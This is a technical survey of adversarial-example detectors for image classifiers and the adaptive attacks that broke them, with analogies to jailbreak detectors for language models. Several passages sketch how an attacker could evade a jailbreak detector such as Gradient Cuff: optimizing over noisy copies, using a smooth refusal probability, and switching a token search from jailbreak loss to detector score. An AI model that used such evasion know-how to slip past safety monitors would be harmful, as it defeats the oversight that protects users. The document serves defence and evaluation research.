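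An attacker who can change an image without limit can always evade a detector, for example by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a truck, which the classifier labels "truck" and the detector does not flag. An undetected attack on an image classifier therefore always exists, and the only question is how small the change can be. Jailbreaks have no such guaranteed solution, because a harmless prompt passes the detector but does not produce the harmful answer. The image record is good evidence that attackers find evasions where they exist, but weaker evidence that evasions exist for every jailbreak detector.

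### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. They first used a static attack that was stronger than those most of the developers had used, and six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed. One detector, which examined the classifier's inner layers, had caught 80 percent of adversarial images with no false positives in its developers' tests. Against the stronger attack, its first stage caught 62 percent on MNIST and wrongly flagged 37 percent of ordinary images.

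Carlini and Wagner then attacked each detector with full knowledge of how it worked. They measured robustness by distortion, the length of the vector of all pixel changes, because a good defence should force the attacker to make larger and more visible changes. Five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

| Detector | Dataset | Average distortion without it | Average distortion needed to evade it |
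|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network that reads the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Test of how typical the last hidden layer's output is | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |

Evading the detector required more distortion in all four cases, but usually only a little more. Only the last detector nearly doubled the distortion, to a level at which people begin to notice something wrong with the digits. It did not work on CIFAR-10, where it rated 80 percent of adversarial images as more typical than the originals. Carlini and Wagner considered all ten detectors completely broken except one that randomly switched off parts of the network.

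To attack a classifier and a separate detector together, they merged the two into one network with an extra class for adversarial images. The extra class's score is the highest ordinary class score multiplied by one plus the detector's output. If the highest ordinary score is 10, a detector output of 0.2, meaning "adversarial", gives the extra class a score of 12, so the network chooses it. An output of −0.2 gives it a score of 8, so the network chooses an ordinary class. An ordinary attack that makes the merged network classify an image as a truck therefore also evades the detector. The multiplication keeps the two parts on a similar scale, so the search takes both into account.

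Keeping the trained detector secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained one copy of the extra-class detector on half of the data, attacked it, and tried the resulting images on a copy trained on the other half. The attack succeeded 98 percent of the time, the same rate as without a detector, with only 4 percent more distortion. In *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin tested nine newer defences against attackers who couldn't see the weights. The strongest attacker had the training data, used the defended model to label it, and trained a substitute model on those labels. Seven of the nine defences raised accuracy on adversarial images by less than 25 percentage points over no defence.

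### A noise test and its bypass

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed an image detector that works much like *Gradient Cuff*. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest score. The detector adds random noise to many copies of the image and measures the average change in the chosen class's lead over each other class. If the average lead over any class shrinks by more than a threshold, it flags the image.

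Roth and colleagues reasoned that adversarial changes are fitted too closely to one image, so noise partly undoes them and moves the scores back towards the true class. In their plots, adversarial images sit in a narrow cone surrounded by points that the classifier labels correctly. On CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1 percent of adversarial images for their best network, with 0.2 percent false positives. When the attacker knew about the noise and optimized for the wrong label across 100 noisy copies of the image, the detection rate fell to 71.4 percent, with 4.5 percent false positives. They concluded that even an attacker who knew of the defence could not evade it.

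Hosseini and colleagues bypassed the test within months. Tramèr and colleagues explain why that attack succeeded after the first attempt had failed. The detector's score is the lead on the image minus the average lead on its noisy copies. The score can be large because the lead collapses under noise or because the lead was abnormally large to begin with.

| Image | Lead | Average lead with noise | Score |
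|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Attack that stops as soon as the label changes | 1 | −5 | 6 |
| Attack that makes the lead as large as possible | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| The same attack, optimized over noisy copies | 40 | 33 | 7 |
| Attack that imitates an ordinary photograph | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Optimizing over noisy copies keeps the wrong label in place when noise is added, but it still gives that label an unusually large lead over the others, which the detector flags. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17 percent of the images. When they also matched the logits on noisy copies, the detector caught none. They expect the attack to be much less effective if the classifier is adversarially trained, because its logits are then harder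 to manipulate.

Hosseini and colleagues used the average logits of each class as the target, both with and without noise. At a 5 percent false positive rate, the detector caught at most 2.2 percent of their images at any of four noise levels. It had caught between 48.8 and 88.2 percent of the images from the attack that only optimized over noisy copies.

They also tested whether a detector could learn to recognize the imitations. A small neural network trained on them caught 62.7 percent, but only 1.7 percent once the attacker added the network's output to the objective. For 25 rounds, they then alternated between attacking the network and retraining it. The final version caught 83.1 percent of the original imitations but only 2.9 percent of images made to evade it. This is strong evidence against detectors that read only the logits, although a larger network or longer training might have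 done somewhat better.

An attacker has less to imitate when evading *Gradient Cuff*. The refusal loss cannot exceed 1, so a jailbreak that the model answers every time, with and without noise, scores zero however confident the model is, and an exaggerated lead would not give it away. Optimizing over noisy copies was not enough against the log-odds test, but it would be enough against *Gradient Cuff*'s noise step, provided that a prompt with this property exists and the attacker can find it.

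### Randomness and missing gradients

Most of these attacks follow gradients, so a defence can appear strong just because its gradients are useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated. They examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, whose creators had all claimed or suggested that they were robust to white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the claims about them held. Most of the nine were built to classify adversarial images correctly rather than detect them, but a detector can obstruct an attacker's search in the same ways.

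Some defences include an operation with no useful derivative. One of the seven replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that a brightness of 0.66 became 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real defence to compute the output, but a smooth approximation of the operation to compute the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step of the attack, but accurate enough to work over many steps. An earlier attack by the defence's developers had reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50 percent. The new attack reduced it to 1 percent with half as much change per pixel, and to 0 percent with the same amount.

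Other defences rely on randomness. One randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its developers tested it with an attack optimized over a small, fixed set of random patterns, and accuracy was 32.8 percent. They thought that covering many more patterns would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at every step and followed the average gradient. This reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier misclassified the image in all ten trials.

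Randomness can even help the attacker. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied was a classifier whose scores varied so much between runs that it mislabelled a given unaltered image 5 to 10 percent of the time. An attacker could resubmit the image until the classifier made a mistake.

*Gradient Cuff* has both obstacles because its search for refusal phrases has no derivative and its noise is random. By analogy, an attacker would replace the phrase search with the model's probability of beginning a refusal, which varies smoothly, and average over many random samples of the noise.

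A loss with many small jumps can also hide a slope that an attacker can use. One classifier that Tramèr and colleagues attacked kept only the largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image altered which outputs were kept, so the loss consisted of small plateaus separated by jumps, and the gradient on one plateau gave no indication of the next. Tramèr and colleagues found the overall slope by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around the image. The classifier's developers had reported accuracies under attack of 13.1 percent for the plain version and 50.0 percent for one with adversarial training. The new attack reduced these to 0 and 0.16 percent, which showed that the small-scale roughness had only made the slope harder to measure.

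A detector that Xingjun Ma and colleagues proposed in 2018 failed differently. It identified adversarial images by their local intrinsic dimensionality, which *CurvaLID* later applied to prompts. The detector computed this measure from an image's nearest neighbours at each layer of the classifier. Its developers tested it by adding the measure to an attack's objective, and the attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues saw this as a sign that the attack was faulty, because an attack with no limit on distortion should always be able to succeed. The gradient pointed towards the image's current neighbours, but those neighbours changed as the attack altered the image.

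Athalye and colleagues replaced that attack with a static one, which ignored the detector and pushed the classifier towards high confidence in the wrong label. It reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2 percent, and the detector passed 97 percent of the adversarial images, compared with 98 percent of unaltered ones. The measure, which its developers had not intended as a defence, had picked up a by-product of certain attacks. Because the static attack was not adaptive, the result provides little evidence about how hard the measure is to optimize against directly.

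### Pursuing two goals at once

Even with usable gradients, a weighted sum of attack loss and detector score can be hard to minimize. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues describe one such failure, perturbation waste, in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). The search pushes the detector score far below the threshold and uses up the permitted distortion before the classifier gives the wrong label. A different weight might prevent this, but the attacker does not know the best weight in advance, and it may change during the search.

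Their selective attack avoids the weight. Each step lowers only the classification loss while the classifier still gives the right label, and only the detector score once the label is wrong. If the label reverts, the attack returns to lowering the classification loss.

The two goals may still conflict, so that each step undoes the one before. The orthogonal attack therefore removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. Suppose the classification loss has gradient (1, 0) and the detector score has gradient (−0.8, 0.6). A step of length 1 against the first gradient lowers the classification loss by 1 but raises the detector score by 0.8. Removing the conflicting part leaves (0.36, 0.48), which is perpendicular to the detector's gradient. A step against this vector lowers the classification loss by 0.36 and, for small steps, leaves the detector score unchanged.

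If the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, nothing would be left and the attack would stall. A defender would hope for this, because every move towards success would also be a move towards detection. But images have thousands of dimensions, so an attacker has many directions that affect one goal and not the other.

Bryniarski and colleagues broke four detectors that nobody had broken before. The table shows the share of attacks that produced a wrong label chosen by the attacker and escaped detection when the detector's false positive rate was 5 percent. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 1 percent of the full brightness range.

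| What the detector looks for | Best earlier attack | Selective attack | Orthogonal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of "honeypot" weaknesses planted in training | 0.02 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| Unusual activity in the classifier's later layers | 0.13 or less | 0.83 | 0.374 |
| Predictions that change when the decision boundary shifts | 0.09 or less | 0.911 | 0.931 |
| Unusual differences between neighbouring pixels | 0.03 | not tested | 0.988 |

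When each pixel could change by at most about 3 percent, at least one version of the attack succeeded every time against each detector. The detector that shifts the decision boundary is the closest of the four to loss geometry. It is based on the conjecture that adversarial images lie near sharply curved parts of the boundary, so a small shift would change their labels but not those of ordinary images. The detector compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second network that sees a transformed version of the image. The attack found adversarial images on which the two networks agreed.

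No method was best in every case. The selective attack did more than twice as well as the orthogonal one against the detector that reads later layers, and Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying either without first studying the defence. The selective rule needs no continuous direction, so it could in principle guide a search over tokens. The search would rank token swaps by jailbreak loss until the model complies, then by detector score.

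Defenders can use such attacks too. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes a method for training a detector on adversarial images made to evade it, with the attacker and the detector improving in turn. Hosseini and colleagues tried the same idea over 25 rounds of retraining and failed, but their detector used only logits.

### Why the developers' own tests missed the attacks

Developers responded to these results by testing more defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then used existing techniques to attack thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, including the detector in "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", and got past all of them, though most had already been tested with adaptive attacks. They chose the defences to represent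 different ideas and reported every result, so no failed attacks were left out.

Several errors recur in the tests that these researchers criticize:

- **Weak attacks.** One detector in the 2017 study caught 99 percent of the images from simple attacks. Against a stronger static attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 percent, with 28 percent false positives.
- **A borrowed adaptive attack.** Roth and colleagues took the idea of optimizing over noisy copies from an attack on an earlier detector. It dealt with the randomness of their own test but not with the exaggerated lead, so a better loss did not always mean a stronger attack.
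- **Too little searching.** The developers of the classifier with the jagged loss ran 20 to 40 steps from a single starting point. Repeating an attack from several starting points can lower accuracy by 10 percentage points or more.
- **Reliance on transferred attacks.** Attacks built on a different model usually succeed less than half the time, so they cannot refute a claim that a defence stops about half of all attacks.
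- **Missing code.** Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is failing for technical reasons. An attack that takes one large step may beat one that takes many small steps, or an attacker without gradients may beat one who has them. Random guessing may find adversarial images that the optimizer missed, or allowing larger changes may not raise the success rate. A plausible equivalent for text is that hand-written paraphrases get past a jailbreak detector more often than a white-box search does, in which case the search is probably at fault.

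Tramèr and colleagues accept that some versions of the techniques they attacked may improve robustness, but say only a strong adaptive test could show this.

### A geometric detector from 2026

Developers now usually include adaptive tests, but they do not always draw the conclusions their results seem to support. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector for models such as CLIP, which represent images and captions in a shared space. The detector uses the geometry of representations, not of the loss. It computes how far each image's representation lies from those of ordinary images, using measures that include the average distance to the nearest neighbours and local intrinsic dimensionality.

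Hasanebrahimi and colleagues prove that an adversarial image lies farther, on average, from a random ordinary image than an unaltered one. The proof assumes that ordinary representations lie close to a common surface and that adversarial ones lie more than three times as far from it. The second assumption may well hold for attacks that distort a representation as much as they can, but it doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately stays near the surface.

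Their adaptive test gives the attacker that aim by adding the detector's measure to the attack's objective. The attacker knows the model and the measure, but not the exact batch of ordinary images the detector uses for comparison. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (guessing scores 0.5) when the attacker alters only the image. The images come from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. The four models are two versions of CLIP and two that combine image and text more closely.

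| Model | Neighbour distance: static | Neighbour distance: adaptive | Dimensionality: static | Dimensionality: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, transformer | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the detector remains robust, and report the same for selective gradient attacks. But in their own Flickr30k results, neighbour distance did hardly better than guessing on two models, which contradicts this conclusion. On the transformer version of CLIP, dimensionality scored well below 0.5, so the detector ranked adversarial images as more normal than unaltered ones. On COCO, a second collection of captioned photographs, neighbour distance scored between 0.68 and 0.74 and dimensionality between 0.84 and 0.93. These areas measure only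 detection, not how many of the images that evaded it still misled the model.

The better results for dimensionality may partly reflect a weak attack. When the attacker targeted ALBEF's combined representation of image and text on Flickr30k, adding dimensionality to the attack's objective raised the detector's score from 0.74 to 0.90. The adaptive test also used smaller comparison batches for this model, which could account for some of the rise. But if an attack penalizes dimensionality and becomes easier to detect by it, the attack is probably not minimizing it well. Athalye and colleagues found in 2018 that the gradients of this measure mislead the attacker's search.

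## The view that they can hold: evasion may weaken the attack

Attackers defeated the image detectors by removing the property that each detector measured while keeping the wrong label. That would not work if the attack depended on the property. For a jailbreak detector, it would mean that flattening the loss around a prompt also makes the model refuse it. The argument that such a detector can survive has four premises:

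1. The attacker has to meet two conditions at once: the attack must work, and the detector must pass it.
2. The conditions pull against each other, so a change that helps with one tends to hurt the other.
3. Inputs that meet both conditions are rare or take a lot of computation to find.
4. The attacker has a limited budget, such as a maximum change to each pixel, and can't overcome the conflict by making larger changes.

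Premise 1 is true of every detector, including the ten that Carlini and Wagner attacked in 2017, so it offers little protection on its own. Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse, but meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet and still leave many inputs that meet both. For example, flats usually cost more near the centre of a city, but a patient buyer may still find a cheap one there.

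### Stability under noise and closeness to other classes

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images: Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) is the most developed attempt to build a detector on this argument. The weakness is that almost every ordinary image lies close to images that the classifier mislabels. Yu and colleagues treat this closeness as a sign that nobody has tampered with the image.

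Ordinary images are also stable under random noise. The two properties are compatible because only a few directions lead to a wrong label nearby, and random noise hardly moves an image along any particular direction. In 10,000 dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves the image only about 0.01 along a given direction. The detector checks for both properties:

- **The noise test** adds random noise to the image and sums the changes in the class probabilities. It flags the image if the sum is too large.
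- **The step test** runs a gradient-based attack on the image and counts the steps until the label changes. It flags the image if this takes too many steps. One version aims for a particular other class, and another accepts any other class.

An ordinary attack stops just after the image crosses into the wrong class. The image passes the step test because a few gradient steps would take it back, but it fails the noise test because noise often changes its label. An attacker who optimizes over noisy copies pushes the image deeper into the wrong class. The image then withstands noise, but it fails the step test because it needs many steps to leave that class.

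Yu and colleagues observed this on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. After about 100 steps of an attack aimed at the noise test, the adversarial images became as stable under noise as ordinary ones. At almost the same point, the number of steps needed to change their labels began to rise above the range for ordinary images. After 400 steps of the attack, the two groups' middle ranges for that number (30th to 70th percentile) barely overlapped.

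When they called the criteria "mutually exclusive", they must have meant that an attacker who starts from, say, a photograph of a cat can't find an image within the budget that passes both tests and gets the label "truck". The criteria can't be mutually exclusive for images in general, because ordinary images meet both.

### The developers' white-box test

To test this claim, Yu and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of the detector and an objective with four terms. One term rewarded the wrong label, and another rewarded stability under noise. The other two each simulated one gradient step, one towards a random other class and the other away from the current class, and rewarded the image if that step nearly changed its label. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 10 percent of the brightness range, which often left visible distortion.

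The table shows the share of adversarial images detected on ImageNet at a false positive rate of 20 percent. The learning rate controls how far the attacker's search moves at each step.

| Learning rate | Noise test alone | Step test alone (particular class) | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

At higher learning rates, the attacker did better against the noise test and worse against the step test, as premise 2 predicts. The combined detector sometimes caught fewer images than one test alone, presumably because each test needs a looser threshold when the two share one allowance for false positives.

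In the worst case, the detector caught 49.0 percent of the attacks at a 20 percent false positive rate, and 26.4 percent at a 10 percent rate. Flagging images at random would catch 20 and 10 percent, so the detector was clearly better than chance, but it still missed more than half of the attacks. An earlier detector, which compared the classifier's predictions before and after smoothing the image, caught less than 1 percent.

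The results were somewhat worse on CIFAR-10, with worst cases of 37.4 and 18.7 percent. Its classifier tolerated only a tenth as much noise, and its images have far fewer dimensions, so they tend to lie farther from other classes. Yu and colleagues advised using the detector only where ordinary images tolerate noise and lie close to other classes.

They also tried an attack that used no gradients and one that calculated the gradients of the step terms more exactly. Neither changed the overall result, and they suggested that their main attack might be the best possible gradient-based attack. They did not claim that the detector was immune to white-box attackers.

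### Searching along a line

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could minimize all four terms at once, especially because only one of them had an adjustable weight. They also noticed that, with the same limit on pixel changes, the attack succeeded 8.5 percent of the time with one standard loss for the wrong label and more than 32 percent with another. This was odd because the difference is usually a few percentage points.

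They traced this to the code. The standard attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every step has the same size. The developers' version used the raw gradient, which can be 100,000 times smaller when the classifier is confident than when it is undecided. The detector's step test also used the raw gradient, so its step count was a poor measure of the distance to another class. Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with standard steps.

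Their own attack did not add the terms together:

1. It ran a standard attack for 100 steps, which produced an image that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. Such an image withstands noise but tends to be too far from other classes.
2. It considered the straight line of blended images between the original and this adversarial image.
3. It tested the midpoint. If the image was stable but too far from other classes, the search moved towards the boundary. If it was close enough but unstable, the search moved away from the boundary.
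4. It kept halving the interval until an image passed both tests. If an image failed both, it started again with a new adversarial image.

An earlier version tested 1,000 points along the line. This took several minutes per image and sometimes failed, because the right point could be less than a ten-thousandth of the way along. Repeatedly halving the interval reaches that precision in 14 tests.

The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0 percent on CIFAR-10 and below 1 percent on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the images. Tramèr and colleagues stayed within the developers' limits on pixel changes.

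### Which premise failed

Premise 3 failed because a short search found images that passed both tests for nearly every photograph. Premise 2 was true as a tendency, and the new attack relied on it, using each failed test to choose which way to change the image. Premise 4 was true but didn't help the detector, because any blend of the original and an adversarial image within the budget is also within the budget.

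Suppose for simplicity that an image passes the noise test if it is at least 2 units inside the wrong class and the step test if it is at most 5 units inside. The tests have opposite requirements, but every image between 2 and 5 units inside passes both. The operator could set stricter thresholds so that no image passes both, but ordinary images in the same range would fail too.

The break applies to one pair of tests. A different pair might leave no gap, or one too hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues also left open whether the detector would have been more robust with standard gradient steps. Their search relied on blending two images in any proportion, and an attacker who has to submit text can't blend two prompts that way.

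*Gradient Cuff* has a test like the noise test but none like the step test, so any conflict that protects it would have to come from the jailbreak itself. For example, the harmful request, which the attacker has to keep in some form, might always pull the model back towards refusal.

A developer could pair the step test with one that counts the gradient steps needed to turn compliance into refusal. This would help only if harmless prompts needed few steps. Chen's plots show that harmless prompts are stable under random noise, but random noise would rarely point in the most damaging direction, so the plots don't show whether a few gradient steps would be enough.

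### Telling a conflict from a failed search

In *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2020) report a result that could reflect either a real conflict or a poor search. Their detector compares the directions in which an attack would move an image, a randomly perturbed copy of it, and a similar ordinary image from the predicted class. These directions tend to agree when the image being tested is ordinary and differ when it is adversarial.

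In the white-box test, the attacker tried both to fool the classifier and to make the directions agree. Against a simple noise test, the attack fooled the classifier 79.4 percent of the time, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.530, close to guessing. Against the full detector, the attack's success rate fell to 53.5 percent, and the area was 0.641. Evading the full detector therefore seemed to weaken the attack.

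But Wu and colleagues took the weighted-sum setting from Yu and colleagues, and Tramèr and colleagues had criticized that setting earlier that year. The attacker also had to optimize 12 similarity scores at once against the full detector. With only three scores, the attack fooled the classifier 74.9 percent of the time, and the area was 0.533. The extra scores may have created a real conflict or just made the sum harder to optimize. Even against the simple noise test, the attack failed about a fifth of the time. Yu and colleagues almost always fooled their classifier at the same pixel limit, which suggests that Wu and colleagues' search was weak.

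A trade-off curve would be better evidence. It shows the highest attack success possible at each level of detection. To find it, researchers need to run several kinds of attack, each with many weights and budgets, and take the best result at each level. A single attack gives only a lower limit on what attackers can do, as does *Gradient Cuff*'s adaptive test.

Bryniarski and colleagues supply part of such a curve for the four image detectors they broke, measuring attack success at false positive rates of 5 and 50 percent. With pixel changes of at most 1 percent, their orthogonal attack on the detector that examines neighbouring pixels succeeded 98.8 percent of the time at the 5 percent rate and 54 percent at the 50 percent rate. Against the detector that shifts the decision boundary, success fell from 93.1 to 76.6 percent, but with changes of up to about 3 percent it fell only from 100 to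 98.4 percent. Stricter thresholds did make the attacks harder, so evading the detector and fooling the classifier conflicted somewhat, but few operators would reject half of all ordinary images for that benefit.

Zhang and colleagues ran the closest equivalent for text, varying the weight on evasion when they attacked their own jailbreak detector. The detector ranks a prompt's nearest neighbours at each layer of the model. These ranks have no useful gradient, so the attacker has to minimize a substitute. One substitute moved the prompt's hidden states towards those of all the harmless reference prompts, and another moved them towards those of the nearest one. The table shows four of the nine weights they tried on Llama 2.

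| Weight on evasion | All references: attack success | All references: true positives | Nearest reference: attack success | Nearest reference: true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With all the references, putting a large weight on evasion lowered both detection and attack success, as expected if the two goals really conflict. The evasion success rate stayed between 0.12 and 0.18 in these four rows. With the nearest reference, more weight on evasion made the prompts easier to detect, so the substitute clearly predicted the detector's score poorly. A third version, which also moved the prompt away from harmful references, showed no clear trend. The evasion success rate did not exceed 0.19 in any version.

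These results are encouraging for the detector, but all three attacks minimized weighted sums of the kind that Bryniarski and colleagues criticize. An attack that switched between the two goals would be a stronger test.

Researchers can also check whether an attack has reached its limit. Tramèr and colleagues did this for another defence in their study, after reducing its accuracy from 55 to 37 percent. Doubling the number of steps and starting from ten different points lowered the accuracy by only about one more percentage point. The defence was also simple and showed no sign of misleading gradients. They concluded that a much stronger attack was unlikely, but accepted that only a proof could rule one out.

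### Proving a conflict

For images, such proofs exist. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, start from the fact that a small change to an image can't put it far inside the wrong class if the classifier's scores change slowly enough. The Lipschitz constant *L* is an upper limit on how fast they change. If an attacker changes the image by at most ε, measured as the length of the vector of pixel changes, then

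lead of the wrong class after the attack ≤ *c* × *L* × ε

where *c* is a fixed constant. Before the attack, the wrong class had no lead, so its entire lead has to come from the change. If *c* × *L* is 4 and ε is 0.5, the lead can't exceed 2. A detector that flags every image with a lead of 2 or less therefore catches every successful attack within the budget, however the attacker found it.

This establishes premises 2 and 3 together, but the detector also flags many ordinary images, because they have small leads too. On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with ε = 0.5, one version of the detector flagged 93.6 percent of ordinary images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2 percent, and the detector still caught at least 99 percent of the attacks. With a smaller budget of ε = 0.1, a detector for a larger ImageNet classifier flagged only 3.6 percent of ordinary images.

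The proof also needs a valid *L*. Some networks are designed to have a known limit, but for standard networks the provable limits are too large to be useful. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues therefore estimate *L* near each image, and the guarantee holds only where the estimate is high enough. On the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, their detectors rejected every successful attack they tested, but the proof covered only 62 to 82 percent of those attacks.

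Developers can also train the classifier and detector as one network with an extra "abstain" class, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) describes. They then try to verify that, for every permitted change to an image, either the true class or "abstain" scores higher than each wrong class.

Such proofs don't cover attackers who exceed the budget. The attack in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) does so with changes that are numerically large but hard to see. The altered images land far inside the wrong class, so the classifier certifies the wrong label as robust. The certificate is technically correct because it covers only small changes, but it gives users false confidence.

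A proof for a jailbreak detector would also have this problem, because prompts have no obvious equivalent of a limit on pixel changes. An attacker can rewrite the whole prompt as long as the answer still provides the harmful content. Limiting the number of changed tokens or the movement in embedding space would make a proof easier to state, but the proof would not cover many jailbreaks that people write.

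## The view that only a robust model makes a robust detector

The third view is that a geometry-based detector inherits the weaknesses of the model it protects, so the model itself has to change. If small changes to an input can't change the model's outputs much, they can't much change a score based on those outputs either. A few image defences that partly survived strong attacks support this view, as does a proof that links detecting adversarial images to classifying them correctly.

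### Image defences that partly survived

The one detector that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken in 2017 relies on dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. Their version runs an image through the classifier 30 times with different units off each time, adds up the variances of the class probabilities, and flags the image if the total is too high. Against a static attack, it caught 75 percent of adversarial images on MNIST and 95 percent on CIFAR-10.

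Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack merged the classifier and the detector into one network, but the detector still caught 60 percent of the images. The attack didn't work well because the variance that the detector measures depends on probabilities, which change too unevenly during the search. Carlini and Wagner then drew several fixed versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and searched for an image that every version gave the same wrong label. When enough versions give the same label, the variance is low, so the attacker doesn't have to minimize it directly. This attack succeeded 98 percent of the time but needed more distortion. The average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10, where the changes were still invisible.

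The attack needs extra distortion because an image that fools many random versions of a network resembles one that also fools a network the attacker has never seen. On CIFAR-10, images that fool an unseen network need about four times the usual distortion. Dropout therefore removes much of the advantage of knowing the exact weights. Carlini and Wagner considered randomization the most promising direction for future work, especially if someone found a way to stop attacks from transferring between networks.

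Adversarial training changes the model instead of adding a test. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current model and adjusts its weights so that it labels the attacked images correctly. In symbols, the developer looks for weights *w* that

minimize over *w*: average over images of [ maximum over permitted changes δ of loss(*x* + δ; *w*) ]

Athalye and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained classifiers in their 2018 study. The better one was still 47 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by about 3 percent of the brightness range. Under the same limit, four defences with obfuscated gradients kept between 0 and 9 percent accuracy. The other adversarially trained classifier kept only 15 percent, even though the attacker could change each pixel by only half as much, so the protection was modest. Athalye and colleagues also note that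 adversarial training had proved difficult on ImageNet, and that training against one kind of change gives limited protection against others.

Adversarially training a detector has not worked as reliably. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen defences, including asymmetrical adversarial training, which trains detectors on images altered to evade them. They cite it as a case where the attack used in training was too weak. If that attack often fails to find adversarial images that exist, the network never learns to withstand stronger attacks. Many defences that combined adversarial training with another technique turned out less robust than adversarial training alone.

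Dropout and ordinary adversarial training both require a prediction to hold across many variations, of the network in the first case and of the image in the second. The broken detectors mostly looked for a trace that attacks happen to leave, which an attacker could remove. To get past dropout or adversarial training, the attacker has to build an image that the classifier places more firmly in the wrong class, which is possible but takes larger changes.

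### A gradient-norm detector for images

*Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Converge and Generalize* (Oberman and Calder, 2018) describes the closest image counterpart of a gradient-norm detector for jailbreaks. Oberman and Calder hypothesized that gradient-based attacks tend to move an image to where the loss is steep. The loss depends on the true label, which nobody knows when the classifier is in use, so the detector instead measures the gradient norm of the classifier's outputs and flags an image if it exceeds 2.45. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 6 percent of ordinary images, 96 percent of images from one static attack and all the images from two others.

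An adaptive attack that also penalized the squared gradient norm of the loss escaped detection 78 percent of the time, but the median distortion rose from 0.31 to 0.81. Spread over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, that is a typical change of about 1.5 percent of the brightness range. Oberman and Calder regard a distortion of 0.1 as just visible, whereas Carlini and Wagner called 1.1 imperceptible on the same dataset, so it isn't clear that anyone would notice the increase. A better attack might also have needed less distortion, because this one penalized the slope of the loss, while the detector measures the slope of the outputs, and it combined its goals in a weighted sum.

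The classifier's training probably accounts for part of the price. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss*, describe the method, which minimizes

average loss + ε × average slope of the loss + λ × steepest slope of the loss

The slopes here are norms of gradients with respect to the image. Adversarial training with a single small step of length ε has almost the same effect as the second term, because the step raises the loss by about ε times the slope. The third term penalizes the steepest slope in each batch of images. By the same reasoning as in the Lipschitz proof, a flat loss around ordinary images is a form of robustness, at least as far as the flat region extends.

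Oberman and Calder's results on CIFAR-10 show how closely slope and robustness go together.

| Training | Average slope of the loss | Steepest slope | Median distortion for a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.90 | 85.21 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial, equal change to every pixel | 1.10 | 35.77 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.01 | 0.59 | 32.13 | 0.30 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.01, with slope penalty λ = 0.1 | 0.55 | 4.10 | 0.31 |
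| Adversarial, ε = 0.1, with slope penalty λ = 0.1 | 1.19 | 31.96 | 0.48 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1, with slope penalty λ = 1 | 1.02 | 18.53 | 0.52 |

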